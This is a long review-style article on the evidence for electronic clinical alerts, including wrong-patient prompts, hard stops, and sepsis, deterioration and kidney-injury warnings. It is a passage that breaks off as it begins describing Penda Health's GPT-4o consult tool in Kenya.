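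Interruptive alerts prevent more errors for the time they take where errors are more common. Five emergency departments in New York made doctors wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 after the change, and that each error averted took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. The average doctor lost 2.1 minutes per shift. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

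The 2016 paper on emergency departments describes a similar project at another hospital, where doctors had to enter the patient's initials and birth year. Near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks. The prompt added an average of 6.2 seconds at first, but 4.0 seconds for doctors who were more used to the system. Several doctors told the project team that they had realised they were in the wrong record as soon as the prompt appeared, before they typed anything.

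An interruption may be unnecessary to make clinicians look at who the patient is. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered 2.6 million orders for 71,851 patients, found fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a near miss in a children's hospital system when the record had a photograph. That matches the effect of typing and takes none of the clinician's time. However, both studies were observational. Staff may be less likely to photograph patients who arrive in an emergency, when mistakes are also more likely, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.

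More distinctive names can also help. Hospitals often register newborns as "Babygirl" or "Babyboy" plus a surname, so a ward can have several nearly identical records. In another before-and-after study, Adelman's group added the mother's first name, changing "Babygirl Jackson" to "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a near miss in a 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit fell by 36% after the change, Columbia University reports.

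Limits that clinicians cannot override can also fail to prevent patient mix-ups. In the later Columbia trial, the software allowed some clinicians to open only one patient record at a time, while others could open several. The two groups had almost the same error rates, 88 and 91 per 100,000 ordering sessions. One possible reason is that a clinician who can open only one record at a time can still open the wrong one.

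Lambert (2022) also found that compliance improved more clearly than errors fell. Two health systems introduced alerts that appeared when a clinician prescribed a drug but the patient's record listed no condition that would explain it. The alerts interrupted the order in only one of the systems. Clinicians added about 20 diagnoses per 100 orders before the alerts and 65 afterwards. Wrong-drug near misses declined week by week after the alerts began, but wrong-patient near misses did not change significantly.

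### The nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Penn Medicine's trial of a warfarin alert is a well-known example of the harm that forceful alerts can do. The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, and it ended early because four patients went without a drug they needed.

The alert was only "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get past it in two ways, as *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) describes. They could enter a diagnosis of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weakened immune systems, and certify in another window that it was still active. They could also bypass the computer and contact the pharmacist, which was slower but was the only option for a doctor with any other good reason to prescribe the combination.

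In the control group, pharmacists followed the hospitals' usual practice of calling the prescriber to recommend stopping the combination. The trial therefore compared a hard stop with a pharmacist's call, and it cannot show how a hard stop compares with a milder alert, such as a soft stop.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts in the alert group and 20 of 148 in the control group. The pharmacists' result is surprisingly poor, given how well pharmacists' advice did in Hussain and colleagues' review. The ten-minute limit may have understated the pharmacists' effect if some of their calls came later. It may also have overstated the alert's effect, because a doctor who reordered the drug after half an hour still counted as having complied.

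Even so, the difference is large. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have refrained from reordering after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the nearly hard stop prevented roughly 85 additional reorders. The four delayed treatments amount to one for about every 21 additional reorders prevented.

Two of the four patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Bell and colleagues report that warfarin was inadvertently discontinued in the two warfarin cases. An alert about a dangerous drug combination thus led to a different medication error, in which a patient who needed protection against clots didn't get it.

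The trial has no data on bleeding, so it cannot establish whether the alert did more harm than good. A rough calculation puts the harm and benefit closer together than the fall in orders might suggest. If the combination caused a serious bleed in 2% of patients (an invented figure), preventing 85 of these orders would avert fewer than two bleeds. A bleed is worse than a harmless delay, but a three-day delay in treating pneumonia or preventing a clot could also kill someone.

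These effects are hard to predict. According to Penn Medicine, the review board that stopped the trial had initially rejected it because the alert seemed so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The hospitals kept the pharmacists' calls, and about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs. For some of them, including some patients with HIV, the combination was appropriate.

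A longer list of accepted reasons, or a rule that released the first dose while a pharmacist reviewed the order, might have avoided some of the delays. The trial tested neither, so its result is evidence against only one alert design, used for a drug interaction that doctors sometimes have good reason to accept.

### Hard stops, soft stops and workarounds

The main review of hard stops, by Powers and colleagues (2018) at Yale, covers 32 articles. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises it. Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. The fourth concerned orders to keep a patient in physical restraints, which doctors must renew. Both kinds of alert improved renewal compared with no alert, but the researchers found no difference between them.

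The "three out of four" result is weaker than it sounds because only one of the four studies compared the alerts' effects on a healthcare delivery outcome. That study found that the hard stop saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. None of the studies compared rates of adverse events. The evidence is therefore better for using a hard stop to prevent an unnecessary blood test, where a mistaken refusal usually does little harm, than for using one to block a drug.

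More studies have compared hard stops with other care, and most favoured hard stops. Individual studies found fewer clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs, more ankle fractures detected in urgent care, and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. But only half of the studies that examined patients' health found a benefit. Published studies may also overstate the benefits, because a hospital that removes a failed alert has little reason to write a paper about it.

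Some clinicians work around hard stops. Of the ten studies in the Yale review that reported users' experiences, three found poor acceptance and workarounds. At one hospital, oncologists had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note template. Documentation did not increase, and users said they avoided the template because of the hard stops. In another study, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. A compulsory pain assessment produced inaccurate and contradictory records because many clinicians completed the form in the fastest way they could.

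False entries made to bypass one alert can cause harm later, because other clinicians and other alerts use the same record. For instance, if a doctor enters a wrong weight to get past a dose warning, the next dose calculation may use that weight. The hospital's statistics would still show better compliance.

Requiring doctors to justify overrides creates a related risk. Roshanov and colleagues warn that this requirement becomes dangerous when doctors accept a recommendation just to avoid giving a reason. In the decision rule from the previous section, such acceptance would raise *f*, the chance that a doctor acts on a false alert. It would be hard to detect because the log would record only that the doctor accepted the advice.

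Software faults also matter more when clinicians cannot get past them. During the emergency department project on patient identity, the prompt went live throughout the hospital by mistake, and staff had to withdraw it everywhere before they could fix it. Testing had also revealed that a doctor who entered the wrong details for a patient was locked out of placing orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. The team corrected this quickly, but in an emergency such a lock could be more dangerous than the error it was meant to prevent.

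Hospitals can reduce these problems. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication-safety bulletin, recommends including doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops. In the Yale review, hospitals where clinicians accepted the alerts attributed this to involving users, redesigning the alerts repeatedly and responding quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to how rarely its hard stops appeared. These are the hospitals' own explanations, and nobody tested them by comparing the same hard stop with and without such preparation.

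### What larger reviews add

Head-to-head trials are scarce, so Roshanov and colleagues used meta-regression, a statistical method, to test whether certain features were linked to better results across 162 randomised trials of decision support. They classed a system as effective if it significantly improved its main outcome, or at least half of its outcomes when there were several. By this standard, 94 of the systems (58%) were effective.

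Systems that required a reason for an override had 11.23 times the odds of being effective compared with those that didn't (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). If half of the systems without the requirement were effective, this odds ratio would imply that 92% of those with it were, so it doesn't mean that they worked eleven times as well. The ends of the confidence interval would imply 66% and 98%. The data suggest an advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

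The requirement to give a reason for overriding an alert may not cause the success. Hospitals may require reasons mainly for important and accurate alerts, which would succeed anyway. Roshanov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational even though it uses randomised trials, and they call for trials that compare the same system with and without the requirement. Hussain and colleagues' review of prescribing alerts found no clear rise in acceptance when hospitals required a reason. A hospital could reasonably require a reason for overriding a few serious alerts, but the evidence is too weak to justify requiring one for every alert.

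In the same analysis, systems that gave advice inside the electronic record or ordering software were less likely to be effective than others (odds ratio 0.37), perhaps because their advice competed with many other alerts. Trials run by the system's own developers had 4.35 times the odds of success. Developers may understand better how to make a system work, or they may be slower to publish a failure. Only 21% of the systems were commercial products, which are what most hospitals use.

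Reviews of later studies have not settled how much more interruptive alerts help than passive ones. In Bell and colleagues' review, 12 of the 13 randomised trials tested interruptive alerts and none tested passive ones. The four studies of passive alerts were weaker, but all found better prescribing. The alert's subject also seemed to matter. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in four of four studies, dose-range alerts in six of seven, and drug-interaction alerts in five of ten.

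Alerts against unnecessary care also have a mixed record. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review of primary care, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts. It found the same in 5 of 13 studies of changes to order sets and preference lists, which alter the options clinicians see when they place an order.

Even a correct reduction in treatment can have a downside. Bell and colleagues describe an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical site infections rose after the hospital introduced it, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable. A study that measured only prescribing would have missed this increase.

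The most relevant official assessment is AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, which draws on 33 articles, 27 of them systematic reviews. AHRQ rates the evidence that medication alerts and electronic ordering reduce errors as moderate, and the evidence that they prevent adverse drug events as low. Studies generally reported benefits and harms separately and in different settings, so AHRQ could not readily estimate the net benefit. AHRQ also excluded alerts about a single drug, reasoning that hospitals cannot scale them up, so the review omits some of the narrow, carefully designed alerts for which a hard stop makes most sense.

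AHRQ also gives a reason for caution about older successes. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers often built decision support for their own hospitals and could keep adjusting it. In one early randomised trial, medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%. Most American hospitals adopted certified electronic records later, and most of their decision support now comes from vendors and is less tailored to local practice. The early results may not carry over to these hospitals.

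Newer work also finds improvements in prescribing more often than in patients' health. In *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (2024), Lampe, Grosser and colleagues reviewed 32 studies from primary and long-term care. Nine of the 15 studies whose main outcome was a process outcome, such as the rate of prescribing errors, found a significant improvement, compared with only one of the five whose main outcome was harm to patients. Five studies are very few, however, and some may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

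The studies of drug-interaction alerts that Holbrook and colleagues pooled also showed no sign that the alerts saved lives. Among 43,413 patients, 0.14% died in the alert groups and 0.07% in the control groups (odds ratio 1.94, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 4.29). There were so few deaths that the difference could easily be due to chance.

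## Do patients fare better when a system warns that they are getting worse?

Several trials found that fewer patients died when a system warned clinicians about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail), kidney injury or general decline. Others found no overall difference, although in one of these, more patients died at two hospitals when clinicians received the warning. Researchers can use deaths as a main outcome in these trials because the patients are much more likely to die than those in trials of drug alerts. Drug alert trials rarely show much about deaths, since few patients die from any one kind of prescribing error.

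### From a warning to a life saved

A warning saves a life only if four things go right. The system has to flag a patient who would otherwise die. The flag has to come while treatment can still help and before staff have noticed the problem themselves. It has to reach someone who can act on it and does. And the treatment has to work.

The success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of every 1,000 ward patients would die without the system. The system flags 60% of those 30, half of the flags come early enough, clinicians act on 70% of the early ones, and treatment then saves a quarter of the patients they act on. Deaths fall by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 5%, from 30 to between 28 and 29 per 1,000. A trial would need about 180,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting this reduction, so a system could appear useless in a trial even though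 no step was obviously failing.

The same arithmetic makes large effects surprising. A system could cut deaths by 36%, as one apparently did, only if each step succeeded about 77% of the time. The calculation leaves out some effects, though. False alarms can lead to harmful treatment, and a reliable low-risk score might help other patients by giving nurses more time for them.

A well-known sepsis model from Epic, whose health record software many American hospitals use, performed badly at the first two steps. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Only 183 of the 2,552 (7%) were both flagged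 by the model and not given antibiotics in time. Even if doctors had responded perfectly to every alert, they could therefore have treated few patients sooner.

In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Wong and colleagues tested only the original model's predictions, so their study cannot show whether patients did better or worse in hospitals that used it.

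### Sepsis alerts on Saudi wards

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised test of a sepsis alert, which ran in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used a simple rule instead of a trained model. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

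According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software notified the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor each had to acknowledge the alert. No specialist team screened it first. The hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch, so the trial tested the alert and the training together.

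All 45 wards began with the alert running silently, and every two months five more switched it on, in random order. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, eventually gives every ward the system, but the patients with alerts come mostly from later months than those without. Anything else that changed over those months, such as a pandemic, can distort the comparison unless the statistical model accounts for it correctly.

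The result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. On wards with the alert, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards without it, an unadjusted difference of 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.3). After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93). Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, considers the evidence moderately reliable because of this dependence on adjustment.

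There is a good argument for adjusting, because patients on wards with the alert were more often admitted with COVID-19 (11.8% against 5.2%) or had weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%), so more of them would be expected to die. But only 14.6% of patients met the rule on wards that showed the alert, compared with 17.6% on wards where it ran silently. If the patients on wards with the alert were sicker, they should have met the rule more often. Perhaps staff recorded borderline signs differently once they knew that an entry could set off an alert.

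The changes in care also look small for such a large effect. The adjusted result implies that the alert saved one life for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 lives. Among the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients on the silent wards, and 80.8% received new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2%. About 330 extra patients therefore got early fluids and 370 got antibiotics. If those treatments produced the whole benefit, they would have had to save about one in five of the extra patients who got them, or nearly two in five if mostly the same patients got both. Closer attention from nurses might explain some of the benefit, as might faster antibiotics, since these counts ignore timing.

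Some patients may have been worse off. On wards with the alert, the adjusted odds of an emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest were 24% higher (95% confidence interval 2 to 50%), the odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher (11 to 31%), and the odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can trigger, were 30% higher (3 to 65%). But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics.

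Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the paper for concluding that screening reduced 90-day mortality without mentioning that it counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home and died the next day counted as a survivor. Stays were slightly shorter with the alert, so leaving out later deaths might have made the alert look slightly more effective than it was.

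Two smaller trials found better sepsis care but no fewer deaths. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, researchers randomly assigned 1,377 patients with suspected sepsis who seemed likely to miss part of the recommended treatment. When software paged the clinicians, 22.7% of patients received the full set of treatments on time, compared with 17.1% without paging (difference 5.6 points, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.8). Mortality was 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without. Even if complete treatment halved the risk of death, giving it to another 5.6% of patients would lower mortality by only about 0.2 points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

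The more recent trial used a large language model to read patients' records and give doctors prompt feedback on whether they had followed the official American standard for sepsis care. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) found that compliance was higher with this feedback, at 82.9% against 70.1%. Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days, but with 301 patients the trial was unlikely to detect one.

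Observational results tend to be more encouraging. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026) tracked death rates before and after four English hospital groups introduced digital sepsis screening. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four. But hospitals that install an alert often train staff and revise their procedures at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the alert.

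### A coloured icon that nobody has to answer

The largest reported reduction in deaths came from one of the least assertive systems. CONCERN, developed at Columbia University and its partner hospitals, estimates whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Most such models rely on vital signs and blood tests, but CONCERN uses signs that a nurse is worried. The supplement to the journal article *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* gives the example of a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six. Another nurse might withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is slower than usual.

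Every hour, the software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which nurses and doctors see as soon as they log in. The icon makes the nurse's concern visible to everyone looking after the patient, and they can double-click it to see the reasons. It doesn't interrupt them or require a reply, and no second team filters the scores.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to show the system's icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. Patients on units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778) and stayed an average of 158 hours instead of 173. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death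 prevented for every 250 patients.

The trial ran both groups at the same time in each hospital, so the pandemic is less of a problem here than in the Saudi trial. The way it counted deaths is a bigger concern. Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first serious event, so they did not count deaths that came after sepsis or an unexpected move to intensive care. The rates of 0.55% and 0.95% include only the 181 and 265 deaths that were the patient's first such event, not all deaths in the hospitals.

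The icon also made unexpected transfers to intensive care 25% more likely (hazard ratio 1.249, 1.093 to 1.426). Earlier transfer may be how the system saves lives, which is how Rossetti and colleagues interpret the result. But some patients who would have died on the ward may have died in intensive care instead, where the analysis would not have counted their deaths.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain only part of the difference. At the usual-care rate, about 314 patients in the icon group would have died as a first event, 133 more than did. The icon group also had about 58 more transfers than it would have had at the usual-care rate. Even if all 58 of those patients died later, they would account for less than half of the gap in first-event deaths. Sepsis was less common with the icon, so a shift of deaths into that category probably doesn't explain the rest. A count of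 all deaths in each group would be more convincing.

Two other features of the trial could have affected the result. Patients often moved between units with and without the icon, so the team dropped its planned comparison of units and analysed individual patients instead. Also, 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group, so more deaths would be expected in that group. The analysis adjusted for time in intensive care, which should remove most of that imbalance.

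CONCERN is still a useful example of a warning that worked without interrupting clinicians. In the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial, a warning in the record's summary panel seemed to achieve nothing without a pop-up. But that warning was meant for one clinician at a busy appointment and was about a problem the patient might not have come to discuss, whereas CONCERN's icon stayed in view of a whole team for days.

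### Heart tracings that predict death

Researchers in Taiwan trained a model to use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested it with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. They randomly chose which patients' doctors would receive the AI's report, along with a warning message sent directly to the doctor if the patient's risk score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population. About one in ten of the patients scored that high.

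Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The interval only just excludes no effect. However, the benefit appeared mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). Chance is a less likely explanation because only these patients triggered warnings, so a real effect should appear among them. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the control group.

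How the doctors saved lives is less clear. In the control group, a high score predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease, so a warning indicated that a patient was in danger but not why. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2% (hazard ratio 0.07, 0.01 to 0.56). If a tenth of each group was high risk, that is about 19 deaths against two. Such small numbers make the size of the effect very uncertain, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the mechanism. Their institution has licensed the algorithm to a computer manufacturer, and 13 of the authors may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

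Unusually, the trial set out to reduce deaths. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main outcome. Two years later, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* included no other randomised trial that reported fewer deaths. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds in other countries or with another team's model.

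### Kidney alerts and the missing treatment

Software can detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, more easily than it can predict death. It checks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The alerts are usually correct about the rise, but by then the injury has already begun, and no drug reverses it. Doctors can still stop medicines that harm the kidneys, correct the patient's fluid balance and look for the cause.

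The first randomised trial found no benefit. At one American hospital, software paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist for each of 1,201 patients with kidney injury, while another 1,192 received usual care. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the alerts did not change how doctors managed the condition. The odds ratio was 1.16 for death (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.68) and 1.25 for dialysis (0.90 to 1.74). The alerts linked to treatment guidelines, but visits to the website did not increase.

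Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, then ran a larger trial, randomly assigning 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. The alert went directly to the clinicians treating them. This time care changed slightly. According to Physician's Weekly, there were more urine tests and creatinine measurements and more frequent documentation of the injury, none of which treats it. Yet 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the control group died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13).

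In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% died with the alert and 8.6% without it. If the groups were equal in size, that would be about 60 deaths against 33. If the alerts had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance at a given pair of hospitals only about three times in a thousand. Wilson and colleagues had planned in advance to examine each hospital separately. But a trial that measures several outcomes at several hospitals is more likely to produce an odd result by chance, and nobody has explained this one. Wilson told Medical Xpress, in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), that clinicians might have given too much fluid or been distracted, but that the team had found no clear cause.

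A correct alert can therefore do harm if it prompts the wrong treatment, and a low rate of false alarms does not prevent this. The possible harm at Yale has not been established. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, although fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse. With alerts, doctors prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, consulted kidney specialists more often and used more dialysis.

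Some researchers conclude that hospitals should pair the alert with a set of treatment steps. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports lower mortality after a South American hospital did so. But more of the patients treated after the change had only the mildest stage of kidney injury, and they would have been less likely to die anyway. The early treatment may have kept their injuries mild, or the alert may have picked up milder cases.

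Seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better patient outcomes, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, while the three randomised trials to that point suggested less benefit and possible harm. This difference is a reason for caution about sepsis or deterioration systems supported only by observational evidence.

### Why a quick response may mislead

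Some of the most widely cited observational evidence comes from TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University. It shows clinicians which patients may have sepsis and asks them to confirm or dismiss the alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The system had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than those whose alert was not (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

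All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast confirmation with slow or no confirmation. It cannot show how patients would have fared without TREWS.

Fast confirmation may also be a sign of an easier case or a better-staffed ward. A doctor might confirm sepsis within minutes in a flagged patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray, but wait for more tests if the patient is confused after surgery, has no fever and has three possible explanations for his low blood pressure. The second patient may be more likely to die because his illness is harder to diagnose and treat, regardless of how his doctor responds to the alert. A doctor on an understaffed ward may also be late to both the alert and the patient.

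Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, but health records contain little about how puzzling a case was or how busy the ward was. The comparison could also understate the benefit of responding quickly if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. A trial that randomly withheld some alerts would avoid both problems.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients just above and just below an alert threshold on the Epic Deterioration Index, a general risk score that is separate from Epic's sepsis model. These patients should be similar, so a sudden difference in their outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. The observational study covered 9,938 patients on four wards of one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to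 assess the patient together. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the study counted fewer transfers to intensive care as a success. It is hard to know whether fewer transfers are good, because a transfer can mean that staff let a patient deteriorate or that they acted in time. In the CONCERN trial, transfers rose and recorded deaths fell. Only deaths and lasting harm can show which system is better for patients.

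### Does it matter who gets the warning?

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, usually nurses and doctors with intensive care experience, who go to patients on ordinary wards whose condition is worsening. Sending warnings to this team, or to other nurses who check them first, should spare ward staff the false alarms and get the true ones to people trained to act.

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested deterioration alerts in two successive randomised trials. In the first, summarised in *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (Mann et al., 2021), the software alerted the ward's nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but patients did no better. In the second, the software alerted the rapid response team directly. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef et al., 2014) found that 17.8% of these patients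 moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when the team did not see the alerts. Deaths did not fall significantly either. The second trial had only 571 patients, so its result is compatible with anything from about seven fewer transfers per 100 patients to six more.

Larger programmes with a second team have had better results, but they were not randomised. Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, had specially trained nurses monitor risk scores remotely. They reviewed each alert and, if it seemed justified, called the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. Ward staff did not see the alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) compared hospital stays in which the patient reached the alert threshold, 15,487 with the programme running and 28,462 without it. The risk of death within 30 days was 16%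 lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Hospitals joined at different times, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that a general improvement in care explains the difference.

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the Epic Deterioration Index in a similar way. It chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. In July 2026, the health system published results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that the death rate fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards, and that the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk.

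The score itself could cause part of such a fall. If staff start measuring vital signs more often, the software will catch more brief abnormalities and add patients who are less ill to the high-risk group. Mortality in the group would then drop even if no patient's care improved. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the response team. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, one of the study's senior authors attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

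| Warning | Who received it | Required reply or second team | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi sepsis alert | Ward nurses and doctors | Nurse and doctor had to acknowledge it | Wards switched on in random order | 15% lower after adjustment, no crude difference |
| CONCERN icon | All nurses and doctors on the unit | Neither | Randomised by unit | 36% lower, first events only |
| ECG warning | Treating doctor | No second team | Randomised by patient | 17% lower |
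| Yale kidney alert | Treating clinicians | No second team | Randomised by patient | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
| St Louis, first trial | Nurse manager | No specialist team | Randomised | No benefit |
| St Louis, second trial | Rapid response team | The team assessed the patient | Randomised | No clear benefit, small trial |
| Kaiser programme | Remote nurses | They filtered alerts, then called the response team | Staggered introduction, not randomised | 16% lower |
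| RWJBarnabas programme | Rapid response team | The team responded | Before and after | 18% lower odds |
| TREWS | Treating clinicians | Clinician confirmed or dismissed it | Fast against slow confirmation | 19% lower |

Neither a required reply nor a second team explains the pattern, since CONCERN had neither and reported the largest reduction. The randomised trials that found fewer deaths all sent the warning directly to the people treating the patient, while both favourable results for a second team come from non-randomised studies. Filtering warnings through a second team may still help. The confidence interval in the Kaiser study includes only beneficial effects, and the small St Louis trial could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

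The type of problem seems to matter more. Warnings about general decline, abnormal ECGs and sepsis can lead to closer monitoring, intensive care or antibiotics, which sometimes save lives, whereas the kidney alerts mostly led to more tests. But this explanation rests on a few trials that differed in many other ways, including the patients, the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of existing care. Software that detects decline has less to add in a hospital where nurses already notice it reliably.

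Staffing could also explain the second-team results. Besides changing where its alerts went, Kaiser paid experienced nurses to monitor patients on other wards, and those nurses might have produced some of the benefit regardless of which patients the software picked. To separate the nurses' effect from the software's, a hospital could give every ward the same remote nurses and randomly vary whether they see the model's scores. To test whether it helps to have a nurse filter the alerts, the hospital could keep the model and staff the same and randomly send each alert either to the remote nurse first or directly to the patient's doctor.

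## Can a language model catch errors during a consultation?

Most of the alerts in the previous sections detect one kind of problem, such as a drug interaction or a failing kidney. A clinician in primary care might see a baby with a cough and then a man with chest pain, and nobody could write a rule for every mistake she might make. A language model can check whatever she types. The fullest evidence on whether this prevents errors comes from Penda Health, a for-profit network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

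Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor after three years of training and an internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders for some common conditions to its electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality programmes. But the rules covered few conditions, and officers still made mistakes in diagnosis and treatment that no rule addressed.

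### Version 1: advice on request

In February 2024, Penda added an AI Consult button to the record. An officer who clicked it sent the patient's details, without the name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and received comments on the diagnosis, tests or treatment. This version commented only when an officer clicked the button, and the officer could ignore the comments.

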